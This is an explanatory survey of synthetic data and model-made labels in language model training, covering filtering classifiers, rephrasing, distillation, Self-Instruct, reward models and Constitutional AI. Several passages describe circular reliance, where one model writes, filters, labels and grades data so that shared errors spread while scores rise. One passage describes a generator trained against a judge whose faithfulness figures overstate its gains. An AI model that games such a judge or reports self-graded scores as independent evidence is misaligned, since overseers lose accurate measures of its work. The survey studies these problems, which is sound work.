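# Synthetic data in language model development and the risks of relying on labels made by other models

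## What model-made training data is and how the feedback loops form

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large set of examples. People once wrote nearly all of these examples, but other language models now supply a growing share. Models also choose which human text to keep, label it and grade answers. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote wholly or partly. A feedback loop forms when a model trained on such material then writes or judges training data for later models.

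The largest developers disclose that they train models on synthetic data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, the company generated training data for that model with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic text and images, some from models the company has not put on the market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro models. None of the three companies states what share of its training data is synthetic.

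### How a language model learns

A model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For example, *highest* can become *high* and *est*. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, say "mat", and adjusts the model's parameters to make "mat" slightly more probable next time. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both report using more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

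Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that on average its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but low perplexity means only that the text was predictable to that model, so a familiar falsehood can score better than an accurate sentence in a rare dialect.

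A model that has only been pre-trained may answer a question with a list of more questions, since web pages often look like that. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and solve tasks. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then collect preferences by showing an annotator two answers to a question such as "How do I boil an egg?" and asking which is better. Training on these preferences makes answers like the chosen one more likely. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result, developers reward the model for correct answers.

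### Synthetic data and model labels

If a model rewrites a cook's forum post about poaching an egg as an encyclopaedia article, and a developer trains on the article, the next model learns from synthetic data, in words that a model chose. If a model instead gives the original post four points out of five for usefulness, and the developer keeps every post with four points or more, the next model learns from the cook's own words, but a model's score determined that they were included. Such a score is a model label, as is any category, preference or grade that a model assigns to a piece of data. A collection selected using these labels can reflect one model's preferences throughout, even if it contains no synthetic text.

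The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a different legal boundary for synthetic data. Developers must report as synthetic any outputs of another model on which they train directly, including AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The category excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. A model's preference between two answers therefore counts as synthetic data, while the score for the egg post probably does not. The template also does not require the exact mix of sources. The public disclosures thus reveal more about what models write than about what they select. Generation and selection need different remedies, because removing generated text from a collection does not restore human text that was discarded for its model-assigned score.

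### Older techniques

Self-training, in which a model learns from labels it made itself, is decades old. Suppose a developer has 500 emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and 50,000 unmarked ones. The developer trains a classifier on the 500, uses it to label the rest, keeps the labels in which it is most confident, and trains again on the larger set. The extra data costs almost nothing. But if the classifier is confident in a wrong label, that label becomes a training example, and the next version makes the same mistake with more confidence.

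Back-translation comes from machine translation. Someone who wants an English-to-French system but has few translated sentences and plenty of French books can run a French-to-English system over the books. Each resulting pair has a machine-made English sentence as input and a human French sentence as output. Clumsy machine English does limited harm because the new system learns to produce the human French. Developers have since applied the same reversal to other tasks. MathGenie, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, starts from solved mathematics problems, varies the solutions and has a model write new questions to fit them. SYNTH, an open corpus released with *It's All Training* (2026), applies back-translation to passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

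Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. A human sentence would supply only the one word. The teacher's probabilities also show the student which wrong answers lie close by. In its usual form the student minimises

L(θ) = E [ Σₜ D( q(· | x₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x₍<t₎) ) ]

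where q is the teacher's distribution over the next token after the preceding tokens x₍<t₎, p_θ is the student's distribution, and D measures the difference between the two. E is the average over the training texts. Outsiders seldom have access to q when a company offers its model only through a paid interface. They see the tokens that the teacher actually produced, and the formula then reduces to ordinary training on the teacher's text. Fine-tuning on text from a closed model is therefore already a form of distillation, whatever name the developer gives it. The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student, which brings the method back to self-training.

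### Why developers turned to model-made data

The supply of good human text is finite. A 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues, reproduced by van Duijn and colleagues, gives a median estimate of 2028 for when developers will have used up the stock of public human text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of generated pre-training text, reports that the returns on collecting more internet data had already fallen off quickly. The web also lacks certain kinds of text. Few pages spell out the reasoning behind an answer, and *It's All Training* gives this as one reason why leading laboratories build internal datasets from their strongest models. OpenAI likewise generates examples for domains, languages and formats in which specialised data is scarce. Generated text is better suited to filling these gaps than to making up for the limited supply of human text, because a model working alone cannot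 supply facts it never learned but can put known facts into forms that people rarely write down.

Cost matters most for labels. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, put the price of a ChatGPT label at under $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This early estimate is for tweets and news articles, which are easier to classify than legal briefs. Still, a gap that large lets developers label data they otherwise couldn't afford to. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes synthetic data as best established in post-training, where objectives are often narrow and human annotation is expensive or slow.

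Developers can also control what synthetic data contains. They can request a thousand exercises on fractions at a chosen difficulty, or many malicious requests to train a model to resist them. Models that use software tools need records of whole tasks, which are scarce outside synthetic data. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, one model generates a question from an imaginary user about the weekend weather in Leiden, a second calls a simulated forecast service and answers, and a third checks that the answer matches the forecast.

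Some tasks have few qualified human labellers. Checking a long proof or a large program can take a specialist hours, and a developer may need many thousands of such checks. Developers still use people for some of this work. OpenAI works with experienced professionals to create examples of knowledge work, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes crowd workers who select preferred answers and test for safety. But as tasks get harder, developers have more reason to use a model as the grader, and people are less able to notice when it is wrong.

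Developers also use generated text partly for legal reasons, since it seems to avoid the disputes over scraped books and web pages. But it brings other disputes, because most commercial providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Anthropic has equipped Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that respond to distillation attempts.

### Four routes from one model to the next

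*Deliberate generation* is the most visible route. A generator expands a small set of seed examples into a large pool. The developer filters the pool and trains a model on what remains, and that model can generate the next pool. The developer knows which text is synthetic and can limit its share or go back to an older copy of the data.

*Filtering by model scores* does not change the wording of human text. A developer may discard pages with high perplexity under a reference model, or keep only pages that a classifier rates as educational. Anthropic mentions classification among its methods for cleaning and filtering data. Filtering affects the next model through the pages it removes, and these missing pages are hard to inspect. A page that the reference model predicts badly may be gibberish, or it may belong to the tail of the data distribution, where the rare cases are.

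*Labels and grades* each carry very little information, sometimes only a choice between two answers, but over many comparisons they shape how the trained model behaves. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the preferences instead of a human annotator. Developers also use models as judges in testing, where the grades don't change any parameters but do influence which version they release.

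*Unnoticed model text* is model output in material that the developer takes to be human-written. Anthropic says its own web crawl for Claude Opus 5 ran from March 2024 to July 2026. Many of the pages will be older, but the whole crawl took place after ChatGPT had made it easy for anyone to publish generated text. OpenAI's crawl runs from about March 2013 to May 2026, so it also includes pages collected when the web had less generated text. Chat logs are a borderline case because they contain the model's replies along with the user's words. Both companies may train on them, subject to users' settings.

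Data bought from human workers can also contain model text, because crowd workers often earn more by finishing faster and a chatbot helps them do so. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarising task had used a language model. They did not extend the figure to other tasks, and summarising suits chatbots unusually well. A later article, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, adds that such use can make workers' output more alike. It also affects evaluation, since researchers commonly judge model labels by their agreement with human ones, and that comparison loses its meaning if a model produced both.

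### One model in four roles

A developer can use the same model on several of these routes at once. Suppose model A consistently gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty. It writes 200 history exercises that contain the wrong year. When used to filter data, it rates those exercises as accurate because they match its own predictions, and gives a low score to a scanned book that has the right year. When used to label data, it compares pairs of answers from the new model and chooses those with the wrong year. It also sets the final test and marks the wrong year as correct. The new model's score therefore rises as it learns the error, and the developer sees no sign of a problem in any of the pipeline's metrics.

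This is circular reliance, in which the data, labels and tests for a model come from the same or similar models, so shared errors go unnoticed. Using different models for the four jobs helps only as far as their mistakes differ, and models with overlapping training data may well share some mistakes. An outside check is more likely to expose the error. For the treaty, that could be a historian or a reference work, and for a computer program it could be a test suite that the suspect model did not write. Developers combine at least some of these roles. OpenAI, for example, says its specialised internal and third-party models may generate examples for purposes that include reasoning and evaluation.

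### Three views of the danger

Researchers disagree about which part of these loops should cause concern. One view is that repeated training on generated data degrades models, with rare cases disappearing first. This is usually called model collapse, although the term covers several kinds of damage. A second view is that the damage depends on discarding human data, and that developers largely avoid it if they keep real data and add generated data to it. A third view is that the main danger is using models to judge models, because errors shared by the models that write, filter and judge the data can spread while every measured score improves.

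The first two views conflict directly, and experiments that replace or keep the old data can help decide between them. The third view is compatible with either. A developer could keep every human-written page ever collected and still use one model to select the pages, choose which answers to reward and evaluate the result.

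## How models write and filter text for pre-training

Much of the text for pre-training comes from the web. Before a new model trains on this text, other models may transcribe it, score it, rewrite it and check the result. A beekeeper's web page about why a hive died over the winter, for example, might contain three useful paragraphs, a menu, an advertisement for honey jars and a few spelling mistakes.

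### Extraction and removal of duplicates

A crawler saves each web page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. A parser then removes menus and advertisements and keeps the paragraphs. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps that follow in FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. FineWeb's developers remove pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites, keep pages that a small classifier scores at 0.65 or more for English, and apply rules to filter out repetitive text. They then remove near-copies within each crawl and apply more filtering rules.

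Copies are common because sites reprint each other's text and crawlers return to the same pages. To remove exact copies, a developer computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. To find near-copies, developers use methods such as MinHash, which estimate how many short runs of words two pages share. Sometimes it is better to keep some copies. Poolside, a developer of coding models, looks for near-copies only within a single crawl. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that pages recurring in similar form across crawls were more likely to contain relevant facts.

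Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, has published an unusually full count of what survives. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company started with 245 billion HTML pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. The later steps, leaving aside pages not in English, went as follows:

| After this step | Tokens left (trillions) | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
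| Sorting by subject | 111.0 | – |
| Removal of near-copies | 52.7 | 52.6% |
| Rule-based filters | 19.5 | 63.0% |
| Filters based on model scores | 9.7 | 50.0% |

About nine per cent of the text remained at the end. The rules also favour some kinds of text over others. Reflection found that a standard set would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text it chose to keep, so it wrote separate rules for each subject.

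If the beekeeper had published a scanned leaflet instead, a model would have been involved as early as the extraction step. Reflection transcribes PDF files with a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text. On blank or unclear pages, this model sometimes repeats itself endlessly or produces text that isn't on the page. A detector catches 92 per cent of the repetitive pages, and another filter looks for blank pages by checking the image rather than the transcription. The new model therefore trains on some human-written text as transcribed by another model, including any errors the filters missed.

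### Scoring pages for quality

Rules can filter out pages with too many symbols, but they can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb released in 2024, popularised a way to make this distinction using a large model without running it on every page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the procedure.

The developers first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open-weight model from Meta, grade 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these grades. The classifier has two parts. An existing encoder, which the developers left unchanged, turns a page x into a list of numbers e(x), and a linear layer turns that list into a score:

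ŝ(x) = w · e(x) + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The developers trained the classifier on 410,000 of the graded pages and set aside 50,000 to compare versions of it. They then ran the classifier over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

Llama almost certainly never graded the beekeeper's page, so the page's place in the dataset depends on whether the classifier scores it closer to the pages Llama graded 3 or those it graded 2. A threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian-led model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, reports that the higher threshold removes about 92 per cent of the text.

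Developers use the small classifier to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026), a study that selects text suitable for primary-school pupils, estimates that grading even the already filtered FineWeb-Edu with a commercial model, Gemini Flash, would cost about $46 million. But the classifier is less reliable than the large model, because it can repeat that model's mistakes and add its own.

The FineWeb developers chose the version of the classifier that best matched Llama's grades on the 50,000 reserved pages, treating those grades as the truth. If Llama undervalued practical advice from beekeepers, a classifier that undervalued it too would have scored well. The developers also trained models on the selected text, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on Llama's grades. On MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist largely of school and university questions, these models did clearly better than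 models trained on other open web datasets. The filter therefore works for that kind of knowledge, but these tests can't show whether something else was lost when it removed the other 92 per cent of the text.

### How far one model's grades reach

Llama graded roughly 400 million tokens, assuming about 870 tokens a page, the average in a recent corpus of several billion web documents. Those grades then determined which text was selected from 15 trillion tokens, more than 30,000 times as many as Llama had graded. Other developers have since reused the classifier, the grading instructions or the selected data.

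*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes how its developers sorted 6.75 trillion tokens of web text by quality with three classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used a translation of FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions, with GPT-4o as the grader. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu instructions to 500,000 pages with a later Llama model, along with its own instructions for judging coherence and information value. Using a different grader removes some of one model's quirks, but the grades still depend on the same definition of a good page.

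Through translation, a classifier's choices can affect training text in languages it never handled. NVIDIA used FineWeb-Edu's classifier, among others, to select English pages for its dataset Nemotron-CC. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the company has since had a model translate English documents, mainly from Nemotron-CC, into twelve Indic languages for further pre-training. A model checks the translations, and people review only a sample. Llama's 2024 grades of English pages therefore still have some influence on the text used to train a 2026 model in these languages.

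The choice of classifier strongly affects which pages count as high quality. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with that of DCLM, another open web corpus, on a single crawl. Only 368 websites appeared in both classifiers' lists of the top 1,000 sources of high-quality pages. NVIDIA therefore combined several classifiers to find more good pages. K2-Horizon's developers likewise sorted each page by the highest of its three scores, so a page needs a high score from only one classifier to reach the top tier.

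Reflection found both public classifiers unsatisfactory. It tested them on a small set of pages that people had labelled as good or bad, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because the set was deliberately difficult and FineWeb-Edu's classifier is meant to score educational value, the result doesn't show that the classifier fails at its own task, only that a score made for one purpose is a poor substitute for a measure of general quality.

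Reflection then wrote instructions for a strong model to act as the judge, had it label several hundred thousand pages, and trained its own small classifier, which reached 0.91 on the human-labelled set. Two further tests used models' verdicts as the reference, but the main test did not. In the main test, Reflection trained language models on the differently ranked text and found that its own ranking made training 1.35 times as efficient, measured by how well the models predicted held-out web pages.

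Scores can also determine how often a page appears in training. Reflection keeps the best 45 per cent of the remaining English web text and shows the highest-scoring pages about twice. Poolside filtered strictly for its first Laguna model, M.1, and ended up repeating the best material too often, so it filtered less strictly for the successor, Laguna XS.2. Models rate each page on separate qualities such as information density, educational value and commercial bias. Poolside uses the combined score to discard 25.8 per cent of web samples, then draws more heavily on the better pages among the rest. It says this recovered about a third of the high-quality pages that its older filters had discarded. The beekeeper's page is more likely to be kept under this approach, though a low score would still make it rare in the training data.

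### Rephrasing and textbook-style generation

Many developers also have a model write new text. In *rephrasing*, the generator follows an instruction to present an existing document's content differently. It might correct the beekeeper's spelling and turn the three paragraphs into a list of questions and answers. In *textbook-style generation*, it writes a lesson from only a topic and perhaps an intended reader, such as "winter losses in beehives, for secondary-school pupils".

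The two methods differ in grounding, which is how closely the output depends on the input. A faithful rephrasing of the page can repeat the beekeeper's observation that the hive had plenty of honey when it died. A lesson written from the topic alone can contain only what the generator learned in training and what it invents. Errors are also easier to find in rephrased text because a checker can compare it with the source, whereas someone checking a textbook passage has to find a reference first. Grounded text can still be false. If the beekeeper blamed the wrong parasite, a faithful rewrite repeats the mistake.

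Microsoft's phi models made textbook-style generation well known. The first, phi-1 (2023), had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 7 billion tokens of selected code and generated programming lessons. It solved 50.6 per cent of the tasks in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, compares this result with those of models ten times its size. By phi-4 in 2024, synthetic data made up about 40 per cent of the training mix. Cosmopedia, an open attempt to reproduce the approach, reached 25 billion tokens.

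Textbook-style generation struggled with coverage because nobody can list everything a model should know, and users expect many things that no syllabus mentions. As Tramel recounts, *Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper by Maini, Seto and colleagues, avoided this problem by starting from existing web pages. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web text in four styles, and found that 85 billion rephrased tokens were about as useful for training as 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text. NVIDIA used rephrasing on a far larger scale in Nemotron-CC, where 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic.

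Current pipelines often fall between the two methods. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) distinguishes natural data, "semi-synthetic" data such as augmented web pages and new solutions to existing problems, and tasks and solutions written from scratch. K2-Horizon's programming tasks start from a standard algorithm, a random snippet of real code, and a randomly chosen difficulty, style and subject. The snippet only suggests a setting, so it provides much less grounding than a page to be rephrased, but it keeps the generator from repeating the same few problems.

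### What affects the value of rephrased text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied the instruction, the generator and the source text separately. In most runs, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from rephrased text and half from original web text, and averaged its results on twelve benchmarks. A baseline model trained only on DCLM's web text scored 13.77. All scores were low because the models were small, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves.

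The instruction strongly affected the score. Turning pages into mathematical word problems gave 15.31, tables 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. An older instruction to write question-and-answer pairs gave 14.58. Plainer rewrites did no better than the web text. Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, and passages of extracted facts 11.81. The higher-scoring formats may have done better partly because they resemble the tests, many of which ask questions. For example, the models trained on tables did much better than the DCLM model at reading comprehension, but worse on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

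Using a larger generator helped little. With Google's Gemma 3 models and the word-problem instruction, the score rose from 13.80 with a 270-million-parameter generator to 15.31 with 1 billion parameters, then fell to 14.76 with 27 billion. This drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the safe reading is that the largest model did not help. A 4-billion-parameter generator did improve results with a more complicated instruction, in which the generator has to plan before it rewrites.

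Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely the generator followed instructions. Given the word-problem instruction, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always supplied a problem and a solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 supplied a complete solution only 68 per cent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to repetition in Qwen's output, which they call template collapse. Of 1,000 Qwen outputs, 115 began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A developer who picks a generator by the scores of the models it helps to train may therefore pick one that often fails to provide complete solutions.

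The quality of the source text mattered most when the original half of the mix was poor. Niklaus and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to rate pages, counting scores of 4 or 5 as high quality and 0 or 1 as low. Tutorials made from low-scoring pages gave 9.63 when mixed with more low-scoring pages, but 12.99 when mixed with high-scoring ones. The second mix also beat high-scoring pages alone, which gave 11.82. This suggests that rephrasing can produce useful training text from pages that a filter would discard.

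The researchers then used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four new formats. Building it took about 14,700 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, made with a 70-billion-parameter generator, took about 352,000 hours.

### Rewarding a generator for faithful text

Benchmark scores reveal little about whether a rewrite matches its source. SynPro, a method that Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, propose, makes this part of the generator's own training. The generator rephrases documents or reformats them, for instance by turning a sentence about the military origins of a forecasting method into a question and answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn a higher reward:

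r = r_quality + r_faithful + 3 · r_influence

A small language model supplies the quality reward by rating how well the text is written. For rephrasing, the faithfulness reward is 1 if the output is close to the source in meaning, keeps its structure and is at most 1.25 times as long; otherwise it is 0. For reformatting, another small model classifies the output as faithful or not. Yu and Xiong trained this model on 10,000 labels from one of Google's Gemini models.

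The influence reward stands for usefulness to the model in training:

r_influence = L(x̃ | M) − L(x̃ | M′)

Here x̃ is the generated text, M is the model in training, and M′ is the same model after some training on a separate set of reference tasks. L is the loss, which is higher when a model predicts the text badly. If training on the reference tasks also lowers the loss on the generated text, the developers take this as a sign that the text teaches something relevant to those tasks. When M stops improving, they update the generator using new influence scores, generate more text and add it to the old.

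In one experiment, Yu and Xiong gave a 400-million-parameter model only 0.8 billion tokens of human text. Repeating that text until the model stopped improving worked about as well as training on 6.6 billion tokens of fresh human text. SynPro raised that equivalent to 34.1 billion tokens, 5.2 times as many. All three rewards contributed, and removing the faithfulness reward eliminated about half of the gain over repetition. The largest model in the study had 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of human text. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and SynPro has not yet been shown to work at that scale.

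The faithfulness results also show how easily reliance on model labels becomes circular. Yu and Xiong report that 96.1 per cent of SynPro's reformatted texts were faithful, against 34.8 per cent for the same 1-billion-parameter generator before training. But the judge that produced these figures had also rewarded the generator during training. An independent check of how many names from the source survived showed a smaller improvement, with the share of texts that kept more than four-fifths of the names rising from 62 to 76 per cent. The generator did become more faithful, but probably by less than the judge's scores suggest. The low starting figure also qualifies the finding that small generators are good enough, since they may raise benchmark scores while still inventing many answers.

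### How much checking developers do

Some developers who generate trillions of tokens check very little of the text. *K2-Horizon* describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training, most of them unverified. The developers remove broken outputs, such as unfinished texts and endless repetition, but do not compare mathematical solutions with known answers or run the generated code. They argue that a model learns from every token in a document, so rejecting a solution because its final number is wrong would also discard thousands of tokens of sound working.

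That argument holds for scattered errors, because correct examples can outweigh them. It is weaker for an error that a generator makes every time, because every example then repeats it. A single generator, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, wrote much of K2-Horizon's synthetic data, including 1.5 trillion tokens of mathematical dialogues. Of the programming tasks it wrote, 73 per cent ended with "Good luck!". The developers deleted this repeated phrase, but a consistent mistake in reasoning would be much harder to find and remove.

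The developers use programs to check requirements that are easy to verify automatically. For 8.6 million documents, a program confirmed that the response followed instructions such as keeping to a word limit or avoiding a certain word. These documents contain 44 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the synthetic total, and the program checked only the form of the response.

### Mixing generated and original text

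In the last step, developers mix the beekeeper's page and its rewritten versions with code, books and other text. Niklaus and colleagues found that replacing half of the synthetic tutorials with original web text raised the score from 12.32 to 14.30, mainly by restoring everyday language skills. The same change raised the score for synthetic word problems by only 0.11. Larger studies of how the best mix changes with scale are relevant to the debate over model collapse.

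Some developers leave out the web text altogether. *It's All Training* reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions straight after pre-training, while the same model trained on web data gave no valid answers until post-training and remained far behind even then. But in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.03, well below DCLM's 13.77. The two results need not conflict, because SYNTH is designed to teach a small model to answer questions and reason from the start, while Niklaus and colleagues' tests compare general-purpose data after a short training run.

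Poolside's Laguna XS.2 uses a moderate share of synthetic data, about 13 per cent of its training mix, drawn from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens. The largest part, on the order of a trillion tokens, comes from simple rewriting of existing documents. More elaborate pipelines that chain several generators and checks contribute roughly a tenth as much. Poolside says tasks that the generator can't solve in one attempt lead to biased output, so the company splits them into steps or uses a stronger generator.

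Poolside also uses benchmarks to choose the proportions of its data mixture. It trained about 60 small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and chose the proportions with the best predicted scores, within limits. In a trial with a larger model, the score on one programming test rose by 43 per cent, while the score on a set of science questions fell by 6.8 per cent. The tests a developer chooses therefore influence the training data and also measure its effect.

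### What the technical reports leave out

Developers disclose different parts of this process. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) names the synthetic datasets that NVIDIA has released, and reports that adding its legal collection to a smaller model's pre-training raised a legal test score from 64.6 to 74.7. K2-Horizon's developers go further and release the pre-training data, the generating code and the names of the generators. They say data pipelines are the part of model development that developers disclose least often in open releases.

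The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts tokens at every filtering step, but it describes the judges only as "internally configured", and its table of pre-training data has no separate entry for synthetic text. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives a synthetic share of 13 per cent, but its account of synthetic pre-training data does not name the generators. Readers cannot check the 13 per cent, because the table of the final mix groups synthetic data with "code-text" at a combined 25.4 per cent. Poolside's internal system can trace a piece of training text back through filtering and synthesis to the source document, but outsiders have no access to it. Without the names of the models, they cannot tell whether the same one wrote the text and approved it.

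## How models write and grade examples for post-training

While pre-training needs only text, post-training needs tasks, each paired with an example answer, a preference between two answers, or a way to grade new answers. A model can supply any of these, and in some pipelines models supply all of them.

### Instructions from a small seed set

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested how far a developer could get with very few human examples. They wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked answer, and had GPT-3, then a purely pre-trained model that could barely follow instructions, write the rest. In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six written by humans and two generated, and GPT-3 wrote new instructions, then inputs and answers for them. For classification tasks, it wrote the label before the input, because otherwise most of its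 examples had the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences without any.

Simple filters removed tasks about pictures, which GPT-3 could not process, and instructions worded too much like one already in the pool. This left 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92 per cent described a valid task, but only 58 per cent had an acceptable answer, and 54 per cent were correct in every part.

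Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained with human annotations scored 40.8. Before training, GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and keep going when it should have stopped. Much of the gain probably came from learning what a response to an instruction looks like, which a model can learn even from wrong answers in the right form. The score measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

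Whereas GPT-3 had generated its own training data, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate examples from the same 175 seeds, then trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. The 52,000 examples cost under $500 and the training under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times. The comparison was small, and Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, like those of text-davinci-003, so Alpaca had picked up that model's style along with the ability to follow instructions.

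### How preferences become a reward

An example answer shows a model only one way to respond, but many requests have several good answers. When the request is for a letter, for example, it is easier to pick the better of two drafts than to write the ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher.

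The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the rewards of two answers, A and B, to the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability is one half if the rewards are equal and about 0.88 if A's reward is higher by 2. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. To fit r, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

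Nothing in the formula specifies who the labeller is. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B in a share q of comparisons, and let p be the probability that the formula gives. The average loss for this pair is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, and solving the first formula for the rewards then gives

r(A) − r(B) = log( q / (1 − q) )

Suppose A is a confident answer and B a cautious one. People would choose A in 40 per cent of comparisons, but the labelling model chooses it in 80 per cent. A reward model trained on human labels would estimate the difference between A's reward and B's as log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, and training would favour the cautious answer. With the labelling model's choices, the estimate is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and training favours the confident one. More labels from the same model make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but do not bring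 it closer to −0.41.

In practice, a reward model matches the judge's preferences only approximately, because it has to generalise from a limited number of pairs. A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can satisfy all three preferences. The reward model then learns a compromise that is still based on the judge's own preferences.

### Labels from written principles

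*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with labels from a model that followed written principles. The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When a user asked it how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite the answer based on the criticism. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335.

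In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers along with one of the principles, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues used the probability that the feedback model assigned to each option as the label (q in the formula above). This produced 182,831 model-labeled comparisons for harmlessness. They added 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on the whole set. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

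When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent, which caps the difference between two rewards in the formula at about 0.41. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. Too much training also made it give formulaic reassurance, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

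Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of the difference may come from changed instructions, because the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, while the workers in the new test had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal. The test does show that model labels could replace tens of thousands of human ones without an obvious loss. People did the final judging, so the evaluation did not rely on the feedback model.

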